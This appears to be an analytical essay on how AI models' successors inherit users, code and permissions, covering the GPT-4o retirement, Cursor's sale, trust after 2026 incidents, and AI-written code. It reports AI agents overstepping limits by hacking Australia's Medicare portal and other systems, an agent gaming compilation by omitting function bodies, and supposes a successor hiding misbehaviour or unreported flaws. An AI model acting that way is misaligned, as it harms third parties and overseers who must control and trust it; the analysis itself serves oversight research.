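When OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, it removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the hashtag #Keep4o, and OpenAI brought the model back for paying subscribers. On 29 January 2026, OpenAI announced that it would permanently remove GPT-4o from ChatGPT, and it did so on 13 February. Four days later, it also removed the most recent version of GPT-4o from its API. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* notes that, as of August 2026, the newest fixed copy of GPT-4o that OpenAI still offered dated from November 2024.

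People wanted the old model for emotional and practical reasons. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts from the protest. About 27% expressed attachment to the model, for example as a companion, and 6.3% expressed both attachment and practical dependence. Other users had built their work around GPT-4o, and paying customers objected that OpenAI had taken away their right to choose their tools. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) quotes similar comments in Japanese and English from soon after the switch. One person compared the switch to losing a companion, and another said the new version contradicted itself.

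These studies collected what people chose to write, so they can't show how many users felt this way. In announcing the retirement, OpenAI (2026) stated that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. But Thurrott's *OpenAI to Retire Several Older Models From ChatGPT in February* (2026) points out that only paying subscribers could use the model menu. By December 2026, about one user in twelve paid for ChatGPT. At that ratio, 0.1% of all users would be about 1.2% of those who pay, which is still a small minority. Everyone else had either accepted the successor or had no choice.

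The protesters did not become attached to GPT-5 when their accounts moved to it. This supports the sceptics' view that people notice when a model behaves differently. But GPT-5 was also more capable, scoring 150 on Epoch's index against about 129 for the November 2024 version of GPT-4o, and many of the complaints were about its manner. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts about new models, paraphrases a user who found GPT-5 like a "Stepford version" of the old one. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT generations, disputes the common claim that the newer models had lost empathy. A harmful successor that kept its predecessor's friendly tone might provoke much less protest than a harmless one that sounded cold.

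OpenAI then worked to win these users over. It says their feedback shaped GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2, which had more personality and gave users controls for warmth and enthusiasm. Some users still preferred GPT-4o after these models came out. *Panicked about losing GPT-4o, some ChatGPT users are building DIY versions* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026), published three days before GPT-4o's final retirement, described people building their own versions of it.

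The protest is also evidence about whether a company could remove a model that people love. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* cites a researcher's warning that training a model to be emotionally attentive can lead users to oppose its retirement. Sourbut expected emotional dependence to become an obstacle to switching AI off, and the protest was a mild case of this, without any sign that GPT-4o was seeking to survive. Users delayed the retirement by about six months but could not prevent it. OpenAI had little to lose by waiting, and would have had a stronger reason to refuse if the model had been dangerous.

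User pressure to restore an old model can also protect people. If the new model is harmful, users who demand its predecessor are asking for the remedy that sceptics recommend, and OpenAI showed in August 2025 that it could bring a model back. But the same pressure does harm if people have grown attached to the dangerous model.

### Cursor under a new owner

Cursor is a code editor that lets developers choose among models from several companies. SpaceX, which had already absorbed xAI, completed its $60 billion purchase of Cursor on 14 August 2026. Two months earlier, Fortune (2026) had quoted SpaceX's announcement that it was training a model jointly with Cursor and would soon release it in the editor. SpaceX could therefore offer its own model to developers who had come to Cursor for other companies' models.

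OpenAI announced on 28 August, in *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), that it intended to stop supplying its models to Cursor and proposed 12 November as the cutoff. It said it couldn't be confident SpaceX would respect its terms, because Musk's companies had violated contracts before. OpenAI's contract gave it a limited time to cancel after a change of ownership. Until the cutoff, Cursor would keep OpenAI's existing models but receive no new ones.

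The cutoff never happened, and Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face* reports that on 12 November OpenAI extended access without setting a new date. SpaceX renamed Cursor "Grok Build" on 30 November, and ITHome's *OpenAI 与 SpaceX 达成协议，前者 AI 模型将接入 Grok Build* (2026) reports that the editor, the agent sessions and the choice of outside models stayed the same. On 2 December OpenAI and SpaceX announced a new agreement that added OpenAI's whole GPT-6 family to Grok Build. Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026) reports that the agreement included stronger protections on how SpaceX may use the models and their outputs, and that neither company disclosed the financial terms.

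Within four months the product's owner, name and list of models had changed, but developers could open the same projects in the same editor throughout. This shows that a product can outlast its relationship with any one model, but not that users would have stayed if OpenAI's models had disappeared. Even then, developers could have kept using those models in the editor by paying OpenAI directly through their own API keys, according to *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build* (Constantin, 2026).

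A new model inherits influence less readily in Cursor than in ChatGPT, for two reasons. Developers can pick a model from a list, so they may need a reason to switch to a new one. The model's supplier can also withdraw it, which gives a company that doesn't own the product some power to cut off the model's influence there. But OpenAI's stated reason for using that power was distrust of SpaceX, not any fault in the model, and it kept supplying Cursor when the deadline came. Clubic reports speculation that OpenAI wanted the revenue before going public.

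Before the reversal, the market research firm IDC predicted instead, in *OpenAI’s Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026), that access to models would become a competitive weapon and that model developers would tie their models more closely to their own coding tools. If that happens, a programmer who distrusts a new model may have to give up the tool as well, so more people will probably put up with the model.

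### Which changes weaken inheritance

| What changes | Who gets the position | Effect on inheritance |
|---|---|---|
| The model, inside the same product | The developer's next model | This is inheritance itself, though attachment to the old model may not pass on |
| The company that supplies the product's model | The new supplier's model | Decides who inherits |
| The product a person or firm uses | A rival's current model and its successors | Shrinks one developer's audience and enlarges another's |
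| The number of assistants a person uses | Several developers' models | Gives the person somewhere to go, but removes nobody from the old assistant |
| The habit of using assistants | Nobody | Weakens inheritance for every developer |

Developers replace models faster than customers leave, so most customers stay through any one change of model, even when yearly turnover is high. Suppose a developer releases a new model every three months and loses customers at a steady rate. If 11% leave each year, each new model starts with about 97% of the previous model's customers. If half leave each year, it still starts with about 84%, not counting new customers.

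If half of a product's users left each year, only about 3% of today's users would remain after five years. A model released then could have a very large audience of newer users, but few would have built up years of habits and private notes with the product. They might have brought both from a rival, however, since people can move their notes and don't have to relearn how to ask an assistant for advice.

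The spread of users across several companies limits how much influence one successor can inherit. A new ChatGPT model in 2026 took over a product with a little over half of web traffic to AI assistants, down from more than three-quarters a year earlier. That reduces the largest developer's relative advantage, but the number of people using assistants has also grown, so a smaller share can still mean more people.

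Later models in general would inherit less influence only if people lost the habit of using AI assistants, and the OECD figures suggest the opposite. The market data also don't show whether people leave because a model has harmed them or because they want a lower price or a better feature. Routine switching will do little to stop a harmful successor if its users have no reason to leave when it arrives.

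## Whether trust survives public failures

A serious public failure could give many users a reason to leave at once. If a model did obvious damage and people then gave up assistants, its successor would inherit very little influence. In the summer of 2026, several AI companies disclosed that their agents had broken into other organisations' computers, which provides a partial test of whether users leave after such failures.

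Such a failure could change use, reliance or *stated trust*, which is what people tell a pollster they believe about AI. One can change without the others. Someone can tell a pollster that she doesn't trust AI and then send the email it drafted for her, and as long as she does, AI can still influence what she does.

### What the agents did

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent was researching Australian medical spending when the statistics portal of Medicare, the country's public health insurance programme, blocked its request for some information. The agent then hacked the portal and read non-public files, according to Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal*. In July, OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and other platforms. In May, a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during one of Google's security tests,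 according to bzh.life's *ШІ-агент OpenAI зламав урядовий сайт Австралії*. Anthropic also disclosed unauthorised actions by its models.

Ordinary users of these companies' assistants lost nothing. OpenAI found no evidence that its agent had read patient records, and Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) says the agent was internal and lacked public models' usual safeguards. The delay in disclosure angered the Australian government most. OpenAI recorded the breach internally in August but didn't email the government until 10 September, and the public heard about it two weeks later.

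Australians have been through much worse breaches. Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026) lists earlier ones, including one at the mobile operator Optus that affected 9.5 million customers and one at the insurer Medibank that affected about 9.7 million current and former customers. Four years after those breaches, Optus is still the country's second-largest mobile operator and Medibank its largest health insurer. The prescription service MediSecure went into administration after a breach affecting 12.9 million people, but companies usually survive such breaches.

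### Stated trust before and after

Americans already distrusted AI before the disclosures, but they were using it more. The Decoder's *Americans are using AI more than ever while trusting it less* reports on a Quinnipiac University phone poll of 1,397 adults from before the disclosures. In the poll, 51% used AI for research, up from 37% in April 2025. Only 21% said they could trust AI-generated information "most of the time" or "almost always", about the same as in 2025, and 20% asked AI for medical advice.

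The longest series comes from Pew Research Center, which asks Americans whether the increased use of AI in daily life makes them more concerned or more excited. Search Engine Journal's *Your Audience Uses AI But Doesn’t Trust It* reports that the share who were more concerned rose from 38% in 2022 to 52% in 2023, the year after ChatGPT came out, and has stayed between 50% and 52% since. Pew took the latest reading on 22–28 June 2026, just before the disclosures began, so the next reading will be the first that could show an effect.

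In September most Americans worried that AI models would act on their own to harm people, but they wanted to slow development rather than stop it, according to CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?* (2026). The Los Angeles Times' *Most Americans say AI is developing too fast, poll finds* (2026) describes a poll by the Associated Press and the research centre NORC in which 64% thought AI was developing too fast, 27% thought the pace about right and 8% too slow. About eight in ten wanted the government to make human control of AI a priority.

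These results show that people were worried after the incidents, but not that the incidents caused the worry. To show a change, a pollster would need to have asked the same question before July. Other events could also have contributed. The heads of AI companies were calling for a slowdown, the president was rejecting one, and data centres had become an issue in the midterm elections.

YouGov's survey, published on 7 October, is more useful because it asked the same people about their worries and their habits. Eighty-nine per cent of American adults had at least one concern about using AI. Of these, 55% used it every week, compared with 61% of the people who had no concerns. More than half of all respondents (53%) worried about people relying on AI too much, and 48% didn't trust AI companies. Opinions differed far more by how often people used AI:

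| How often people use AI | Say its effect on society is positive | Say it is negative |
|---|---|---|
| Every week | 52% | 22% |
| Every month, but not every week | 25% | 42% |
| Less than once a month | 10% | 61% |
| Never | 6% | 75% |

YouGov can't tell whether using AI makes people like it or whether people who like it use it more. Either way, AI has the least influence over the people who dislike it most, because they hardly use it. A new scandal could lower their opinion further without taking many users away from the next model.

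The largest comparable survey outside the United States is older. For *Trust, Attitudes and Use of Artificial Intelligence*, Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues (2025) questioned more than 48,000 people in 47 countries in late 2024 and early 2025. Sixty-six per cent used AI regularly, but only 46% were willing to trust it. In the 17 countries the team had also surveyed in 2022, trust had fallen while use had grown. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without checking its accuracy. People may misremember or understate this, but it suggests that low trust doesn't make people careful.

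### Use and purchases since the disclosures

About half of American adults were using chatbots in October 2026, but only 8% were using them for information about the midterms, according to Pew Research Center's *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information* (2026), which surveyed 5,273 people three weeks before the elections. Of that 8%, 71% used a chatbot to check claims they had come across elsewhere, and 40% (about 3% of all adults) wanted suggestions on how to vote. People seem to avoid using chatbots for some decisions they consider important, although Pew didn't ask why, and many may never have considered asking a chatbot about an election.

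Observers could easily blame an incident for an unrelated drop in use. Digiday's *Comscore data shows how AI discovery is splintering beyond ChatGPT* (2026) reports that desktop conversations with Claude fell from nearly 40 million in April 2026 to 22.3 million in June, before any of the disclosures. If the same fall had begun in August, it would have looked as if users were leaving because of the break-ins.

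Nothing on that scale has appeared in the totals since. ChatGPT still had more than a billion weekly users in December, and the Census Bureau's November figure for American firms was well above the previous year's. These figures rule out a collapse, but growth could hide a smaller loss. If an assistant would have gained three million users in a month and a scandal drives one million away, its developer can still report a gain of two million.

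Companies hold the data that would settle this. Daily ChatGPT use in Australia probably tracks use in New Zealand in normal times, so if the two diverged after 24 September, that would suggest the Medicare case had an effect. The same comparison could cover permissions, since a firm might keep its chatbot but stop agents from signing in to websites, and that change wouldn't show up in a count of users.

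There is even less evidence about purchases. Nobody seems to have published a count of contracts that firms or governments cancelled because of the incidents. SpaceX signed its new agreement with OpenAI after the incidents, but it is one buyer with its own reasons, and its choice doesn't show what a bank or a hospital decided.

The Australian government's reaction is better documented. On 10 November it announced a safety regulator and mandatory standards for every company that wants to operate frontier AI in the country (ABC News, *Australia to launch AI safety regulator after OpenAI's breach*, 2026). It also accepted all 18 recommendations of a rapid review. One is for a new criminal offence for companies that fail to take reasonable steps to stop their models from doing harm (Information Age, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*, 2026).

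The breach probably made these plans stricter, but Australia was preparing AI laws for 2027 before the breach became public. TimesLIVE's *Australia steps up response to AI after OpenAI bot breaches health system* (2026) reports that the government had already been taking a harder tone. HeadTopics' *Australia to introduce mandatory AI safety standards and criminal penalties* reports that the federal police did not investigate because nobody had formally reported a crime, and that observers expect no consequences for OpenAI. The deputy prime minister, Richard Marles, said that AI was "not a technology we can run away from" and that the country had to work with the companies that develop it.

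The clearest response to the 2026 incidents came from the Australian government, which plans to restrict AI companies but keep dealing with them. As a result, a later model may inherit fewer permissions in Australia but nearly as many users.

### What experiments on errors found

The classic experiments suggest that people would react more strongly. In *Algorithm Aversion* (Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey, 2015), participants made forecasts, such as how well business students would do, and chose whether to tie their pay to a statistical model's forecasts or a human's. They forgave the human's errors more easily than the model's. Those who had first watched the model forecast, and so had seen it make mistakes, chose it less often than those who hadn't, even when they had seen it beat the human.

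A later paper by the same researchers, *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion* (2018), found that people were much more willing to use an imperfect model if they could adjust its forecasts, even slightly. Users of assistants have far more control, because they can edit every draft or ask for another. This may be partly why people keep using chatbots that they know make things up. Agents that act in a logged-in account give users less control, so people might abandon them sooner after an error.

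People can quickly lose confidence in a language model that gives wrong answers with high confidence. In *A Diachronic Perspective on User Trust in AI under Uncertainty*, Dhuliawala, Zouhar and colleagues (2023) had participants bet money on whether a question-answering system was right, with the system's confidence displayed. A few confident mistakes made participants bet less well, and their trust recovered very slowly after the system became reliable again. Because participants had money at stake, the experiment measured something close to reliance and not just opinion.

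Researchers have also studied whether people blame other systems when one fails. Longoni, Cian and Kyung (2023) ran 13 studies with 3,724 participants for *Algorithmic Transference*. In one kind of scenario, participants read that either an algorithm or a person had made errors in allocating government benefits, then judged a different algorithm or person doing similar work. An algorithm's failure damaged the reputation of other algorithms more than a person's failure damaged that of other people, apparently because participants saw AI systems as much alike.

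If the same holds for assistants, a successor inherits its predecessor's bad reputation as well as its good one, and rivals' reputations suffer too. A user who thinks all assistants are equally likely to misbehave has no reason to switch to another, so she either keeps the one she has or gives up assistants. But the systems in these scenarios had no brand or personality, and people who talk to both Claude and ChatGPT every day may well tell them apart.

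News of a break-in also differs from the errors in these experiments, where participants saw a system fail at the task they were about to give it. The delivery coordinator who reads about a hacked statistics portal learns nothing new about her email drafts, which are as good as before. If anything, the experiments suggest that a run of bad drafts would change her habits more than an international incident would.

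Researchers haven't settled how users respond when a developer announces that it has replaced the model that failed. Some users might not hold the failure against the new model and might start relying on it straight away. An experiment could give all participants the same bad answers, tell half of them that a new model had taken over, and compare how soon each group went back to accepting answers unchecked.

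### Nuclear power after Fukushima, Facebook after Cambridge Analytica

IPS Journal's *Tech's own goal* argues that public distrust can derail an entire technology in a crisis, citing Germany's reaction to the Fukushima nuclear disaster of March 2011. Germany did close all its nuclear plants, but the accident had very different results elsewhere. A similarly famous scandal did Facebook little harm when the public learned in March 2018 that the consulting firm Cambridge Analytica had obtained data on up to 87 million users, by Facebook's estimate.

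| | Before | After | Who could act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nuclear power in Germany | 17 reactors | 9 by the end of 2011, none since April 2023 | A government that could close plants by law |
| Nuclear power in Japan | 54 reactors | None running from September 2013 to August 2015, slow restarts since | A new regulator, the courts and local governments |
| Nuclear power in China | 13 reactors | More than 50 by 2023 | A central government that wanted more of them |
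| Facebook | 1.40 billion daily users in December 2017 | 1.52 billion in December 2018 | A US regulator that could fine the company |

Distrust alone doesn't explain the difference. Germany had a large anti-nuclear movement long before 2011 and had already passed one law to phase out its reactors. Angela Merkel's government had extended the plants' lives only a few months before the accident, then reversed itself as public opposition grew. It could do so because coal, gas, renewables and imports could replace the electricity, at a price. Households also didn't have to change how they used electricity.

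China's government needed much more electricity and faced no election. It paused approvals for new plants, checked existing ones and then carried on building. In Japan, where the harm was closest and well over 100,000 people had to leave their homes, most reactors stayed shut for years even though imported fuel was expensive.

Facebook's users, by contrast, had to leave one at a time, and each would have left friends behind. In a Pew survey a few months after the scandal, 42% of the site's adult users in the United States had taken a break of several weeks or more during the past year, and 26% had deleted the app from their phones. Yet 68% of American adults used Facebook in early 2018 and 69% a year later. In Europe, daily users fell from 282 million to 278 million and returned to 282 million by the end of 2018. The service stayed open after the Federal Trade Commission fined the company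 $5 billion in 2019.

Genetically modified food shows that a product can be widely used even when stated trust in it is low. IPS Journal reports that the share of Americans who thought such food was safe fell to 37% by 2014 and 27% by 2020. American farmers still plant modified varieties on more than nine-tenths of their maize and soya land. Shoppers rarely seek out these crops but buy food that contains them, much as people who use a search engine or an office program get whichever AI model the company has built in.

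### What would make a failure last

These cases suggest that a failure permanently closes a channel when people can see the harm, they have an alternative, and an authority is able to act. The 2026 incidents met all three conditions only weakly.

Albanese called the direct effects of the Medicare breach minor. A failure that emptied customers' bank accounts would be much harder to ignore, and if it happened in the assistant people use every day, they would also learn something about their own risk. Even then, the harm would have to be easy to trace to the model, and users who take bad pension advice may not find out for twenty years.

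Most of the alternatives to an assistant are other assistants. Google and Anthropic had their own incidents to explain, so a customer who left OpenAI over the Hugging Face attack had few large developers with a clean record to choose from. A firm could also do the work without an assistant, but that gets harder as it hires more people who have never worked without one.

The regulatory powers that Australia announced cover penalties, independent assessments and a duty to report incidents quickly. These look more like Facebook's fine than Germany's closures. A regulator could go further and order a developer to withdraw a model, but if the developer then put an older one back into the same product, that product would remain a channel for the next model.

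Distrust can still hurt AI companies gradually by making money and permits harder to get. IPS Journal points out that OpenAI and Anthropic spend more than they take in, and that they need more customers, government buyers and permission to build data centres. When the Medicare news broke, both companies had partnerships with large Australian data centres that were waiting for government clearance, TimesLIVE reports. Experts thought the authorities might now press harder on whether such a company benefits the country. A refusal would limit how fast the company could grow, but existing users would keep their assistants.

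Timing also makes rules more likely than users to restrain a successor. If it behaves well until it has a reason not to, people will see no scandal while they can still leave. Any limits it faces when it starts to misbehave will have to come from rules that governments and firms wrote after earlier, smaller failures by less careful models.

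## AI-written code in production software

A regulator can order a developer to withdraw a model, but the programs the model wrote for customers will keep running. If the model helped write a firm's payroll program, the employees don't have to trust AI to get paid, and most may never know that AI was involved.

A new model doesn't automatically gain influence from code that earlier models wrote. It can change what that code does only if someone lets it edit the code or it finds a flaw it can exploit. Its influence therefore depends on who maintains the code and how well anyone else understands it.

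### What the published shares count

Programmers usually submit a change as a *pull request*, a proposed edit that colleagues can review before someone merges it into the shared code. Estimates of AI's part in this work are based on different measures.

Google's figure, reported by Jacobs in *Google says AI now generates 75% of its new code*, covers new code that AI generates and engineers then review. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* counts the merged lines of production code that the company can trace to Claude. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) uses one software company's labels on its pull requests. *GitHub's own data shows coding agents opened 110 million pull requests* (Rojas, 2026) gives a count from GitHub, the largest platform for storing and sharing code.

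Three other estimates don't rely on a company's count of its own work. *Who is using AI to code?* (2025) used a program trained to recognise AI-written functions (small units of code) in 80 million changes to public projects. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) looked for visible traces of AI in pull requests to open-source AI projects. The software company Sonar asked 1,149 technology professionals for their estimates, according to EconoTimes' *Google Says AI Generated 75% of Its New Code* (2026).

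| What the figure counts | AI's share | Date |
|---|---|---|
| New code at Google | 75% | April 2026 |
| Lines merged at Anthropic | Over 80% | May 2026 |
| Pull requests at one mid-sized software company | About 90% | April 2026 |
| Pull requests on GitHub that agents started | Over 40%, up from 17% in March | September 2026 |
| Merged pull requests in open-source AI projects with traces of AI | At least 17% | April–June 2026 |
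| Python functions by US contributors to public projects | 30% | December 2024 |
| Code that AI generated or significantly assisted, by survey respondents' estimates | 42% | 2025 |

Anthropic's leaders have given higher figures of 90% or more, which include scripts and experimental code. Redwood Research doubted an earlier such claim in *Is 90% of code at Anthropic being written by AIs?* Other companies' claims range from 20–30% at Microsoft to 84% at Chime, but Thubron points out in *Anthropic says more than 90% of its code is now written* that some refer to new code and others to shipped code or any work done with AI's help.

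The independent figures are low partly because of how researchers got them. The estimate for Python functions predates the sharp rise in AI-labelled changes that *Debt Behind the AI Boom* (2026) records from mid-2025. Counting traces of AI use gives only a minimum, since many programmers use AI without leaving any. The GitHub figure could overstate AI's contribution to finished software, because it includes pull requests that nobody merged, and studies cited by He and colleagues found that projects accepted agents' requests less often than people's.

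None of these figures measures AI's share of the code in production. The codebase of the company that He and colleagues studied grew from about 4 million lines to 6.5 million between 2024 and 2026. Even if AI had written all the added lines, they would make up only 38% of the total, though AI may also have rewritten some of the old ones. Merged code may also be part of a test that never runs for customers, or a programmer may delete it a week later. He and colleagues cite a study which found that agent-written code changes more after it is merged. So AI-written code may not last as long as its volume suggests, but AI's share doesn't fall if agents also write the replacements.

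A later model could gain leverage through code that an earlier model wrote if people cannot maintain it cheaply without AI, if they no longer understand it well enough to supervise changes, or if it contains accidental flaws that a more capable model can find. Any of these could happen even if the earlier model had no goals.

### Maintenance that only AI does cheaply

Suppose an assistant wrote the program that the delivery coordinator's firm uses to plan its routes. The firm has no programmers, so when a supplier changes the format of its data, someone asks the assistant to fix the program. The next model takes over this job and the permission to edit the program. The firm could hire a programmer instead, but she would first have to learn a program that nobody there has ever read.

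AI can be far cheaper than the programmers larger firms employ. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude shipped more than 800 fixes that greatly reduced one class of errors. The engineer overseeing the work estimated that a person would have needed four years to do it. At the company studied by He and colleagues, spending on the coding tool Claude Code reached $856 per developer in April 2026, a small fraction of a programmer's monthly pay.

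People may still be able to maintain what AI writes. He and colleagues cite a controlled experiment that found no penalty when developers later extended code others had written with AI's help. They also cite studies in which AI increased *technical debt*, the shortcuts in a program that make later changes harder. At Anthropic, many employees thought Claude's code was worse than their colleagues' in late 2025 and about as good by mid-2026, though they don't all agree.

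If AI-written code stays readable, a firm that stops using AI will pay more and work more slowly, but it can still keep its programs running. It would be much worse off if the code had grown so quickly that nobody had read it.

### Code that fewer people have read

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of the company that He and colleagues studied asked its engineers to use AI to double the number of pull requests they merged within a year. The company reached that target in the tenth month. The researchers followed 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

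By then there were 3.1 times as many pull requests as in early 2025 but only 1.5 times as many people reviewing them, or about twice as many pull requests per reviewer. The share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, while the share with an automated AI review rose from about 19% to 84%. Nearly all of the drop in human review was in reviews with written comments, which fell from 39% of pull requests to 21%, while approvals without a comment stayed at about half.

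AI-written code did the company no visible harm. Programmers reversed merged changes no more often than before, and they weren't especially likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix. But these measures cover only a short period and miss defects that nobody has noticed. Reviewers also still checked AI-written changes. Compared with other changes by the same author in the same month, and adjusting for size, these changes got about 9% more human comments and took about 20% longer to merge after the first human review.

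This was only one company, unusually enthusiastic about AI and with no limits on spending. Even there, most of the gain in output came from projects begun since 2022. The gain in older projects was small and not statistically significant. A bank that runs on forty-year-old programs may therefore rely on AI for much less of its code than a young software firm does.

Bodkin and colleagues found a similar strain on reviewers in open-source AI projects. Between early 2024 and the second quarter of 2026, the typical regular contributor's code output rose by 183%. Human comments per thousand lines fell to 36% of their earlier level on pull requests with traces of AI, and to 46% on those without. Because comments fell on both, the cause may be the volume of code more than who or what wrote it, although some pull requests without those traces probably contained AI-written code too. People still formally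 reviewed about 80% of the pull requests without traces of AI.

A person may approve a change without comment because she fully understands it, so these figures are only indirect evidence about comprehension. Randomised experiments by Shen and Tamkin (2026), which Bodkin and colleagues cite, provide better evidence. Developers who learned a new programming library with AI's help understood the concepts less well, and were worse at reading and debugging code, than those who learned without it. On average, they weren't significantly faster either. But like the experiment with mathematics students, these experiments tested people who were still learning.

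Some programmers have largely stopped reading code. Bodkin and colleagues quote the OpenAI researcher Daniel Selsam, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". This is only one person's account, but it matters because he works at an AI company, and AI companies' code trains their next models. If a flaw in that code affects a model's training, the company may have to train the model again, or may never find the flaw.

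Fewer people may also maintain the free, shared components that other programs depend on. *Vibe Coding Kills Open Source* (2026), an economic analysis, argues that programmers who use these components through an AI have less direct contact with the volunteers and companies behind them, many of whom rely on that contact for their reward. If these maintainers give up, whichever AI model is available could take over work that people used to do.

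Bodkin and colleagues propose a direct test of whether AI companies understand their own work. Independent auditors would choose a piece of work and ask the team responsible to explain its design and behaviour without AI's help. If nobody on the team could, the company would have to pause the release of any system that depended on the work. The test wouldn't require the team to explain why a trained model behaves as it does, since nobody can do that fully yet.

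This would also reveal a problem that the figures on reversed changes can't. A program may work well for years under a well-behaved model even though nobody at the firm understands it. This starts to matter when a successor model proposes a harmful change and the person who has to approve it can't tell that it is harmful.

### Flaws that a stronger model can find

AI-written code often contains accidental flaws. In 2025 the security firm Veracode found that such code passed security checks only 55% of the time, according to *AI Coding Writes 75% of Google Code but Fails Security* (Blake, 2026). The figure comes from a general report on AI-generated code, although the title could suggest a test of Google's programs. Veracode also sells security checks, and models have improved since then.

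To learn whether people would have had a lower failure rate than AI, researchers need to compare AI-written code with similar human-written code. *A Large-Scale Comprehensive Measurement of AI-Generated Code in Real-World Repositories* (2026) describes one method, which pairs each piece of code that AI probably wrote with human-written code that resembles it in project, programming language, location and size. Without this matching, a difference in failure rates might only reflect that people use AI more in young or carelessly run projects.

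A later model might find flaws that the earlier model and its human reviewers missed, but that would depend far more on its ability than on whether its predecessor wrote the code. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, a defensive programme, Anthropic's Mythos Preview found more than 10,000 serious vulnerabilities in some of the world's most important software, much of which people presumably wrote before AI could write code.

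Code is also readable by any capable model from any company, so defenders can use a new model to search old code before anyone else does. Anthropic estimates that automated review by Claude would have caught about a third of the bugs behind past incidents on its website claude.ai. After Glasswing's first weeks, the main difficulty for defenders had shifted from finding flaws to repairing them quickly enough.

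A successor could still have three advantages over an outsider. If it maintains a firm's private code, it can read code that an outsider can't, though this access comes from its permissions and would be the same if people had written the code. It may also learn of a flaw before anyone has fixed it. And models from one developer may tend to miss the same mistakes, so a related model that reviews the old model's code may overlook its errors.

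Researchers could test whether being a successor to the model that wrote some code helps a new model find flaws in it. They could give the new model code with known accidental flaws, written by its predecessor, by a rival's model and by people, with the three sets matched for difficulty, and then give the same code to an equally capable model from another company. If the new model did unusually well only on its predecessor's code, a firm would have reason to treat that combination as a special risk. If it did unusually badly there, the firm should have another company's model check the code.

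A second company's model would be useful in any case, because a firm that asks a suspect model to search for flaws relies on it to report everything it finds. An unrelated model can find flaws the first model left out.

### Rewriting Bun in eleven days

A firm that no longer trusts its old code can replace it, but rewriting a large program by hand is slow. The Pragmatic Engineer's *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* describes how a nine-month estimate can become more than two years because programmers keep adding features to the old version while others write the new one.

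AI can be much faster. Bun, a program that runs JavaScript, has over 22 million downloads a month. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wrote the first version before language models could help. Anthropic bought Bun in December 2025. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, Sumner (2026) describes how he used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 to move Bun's 535,496 lines of code from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors.

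Sumner first spent about three hours discussing with Claude how to translate Zig's patterns into Rust, and had Claude turn the discussion into a written guide. After a trial on three files, up to 64 copies of Claude worked in parallel on all 1,448 files. One copy translated a file, two others looked for mistakes without seeing the first one's reasoning, and a fourth applied the corrections. The first complete draft didn't work at all, and at one stage compiling it produced about 16,000 errors. At another stage, Claude got parts of the program to compile by leaving out the contents of functions, until Sumner changed the reviewers' instructions.

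Eleven days after the start, the new version passed all of Bun's existing tests on every platform, and Sumner merged it. At Anthropic's public prices, the work would have cost about $165,000. He estimates that three engineers who knew the program well would have needed a year.

The new version of Bun had 19 known regressions, or things that had worked before and no longer did, and the team has fixed them all. In one, Claude had left a temporary number in place, which sharply reduced how many long file names Bun could handle. The tests missed this, but real projects reached the limit. The new version also fixed 128 bugs in the old one. In July, Willison (2026) found traces of the new version inside Claude Code and concluded that it was running on millions of devices.

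This is encouraging for sceptics of the inheritance argument. A firm that stops trusting a model might be able to replace half a million lines of its code in less time than it takes to recruit a programmer. But Sumner works for the company whose model he used, and Bun was unusually well prepared, with over a million automated checks that worked with either language. Many firms have nothing comparable, so they couldn't easily tell whether replacement code did the same job.

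Claude also did nearly all the replacing and most of the checking. The merged change added 1,009,272 lines. To read them all in eleven days, Sumner would have had to read about 64 lines a minute without sleeping. He read a lot of the code, but mostly he checked that the reviewing agents were catching mistakes. After the merge, an Anthropic AI tool ran 11 rounds of security review on the program.

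A rewrite like this replaces the old model's code with the newest model's. That helps if the firm is worried about a flaw the old model left. If the firm is worried about the new model, a rewrite adds risk, because that model writes every part of the program at once instead of editing a few lines at a time. The firm could reduce this risk by using another company's model, or an older one it has more reason to trust, provided that model is good enough.

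Sumner's team kept much of its understanding of the code because he had Claude follow the old structure closely instead of redesigning it. He thinks anyone who understood the Zig version can understand the Rust one. So the team can still work without Claude, at the old human speed. A firm could test whether it has the same option by having its programmers fix two real bugs without AI, one in code from before 2024 and one in code AI has written since, and comparing how long they take.

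## Integration as a means of oversight

The company recorded every change, its author and its reviewers, so he and his colleagues could count the pull requests that nobody had reviewed. If the programmers had pasted code from a chatbot into files on their own laptops, AI might have influenced the software just as much, but nobody could have measured it. This suggests a defence of integration, since the connections that would give a successor its influence also help people notice a problem, trace its cause and fix it.

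| Connection | How it carries influence | How it can help with oversight |
|---|---|---|
| User accounts | They bring the same people back to whichever model is running | The provider can trace misuse to one user and restrict that user |
| Logs | Past conversations supply memory and training data | Investigators can reconstruct what a model did |
| Permissions | The model can act in mail, calendars and code | An administrator can narrow or withdraw them |
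| Central servers | A new model can reach every user within days | The developer can try it on a few users first and restore the old one |
| Usage data | The developer learns what keeps people coming back | Researchers can measure how people use the assistant |

Without such connections, people would have to judge assistants largely from anecdotes. Sharma and colleagues could find a pattern that occurs once in 6,000 conversations only because Anthropic had so many conversations to study.

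### Learning from gradual release

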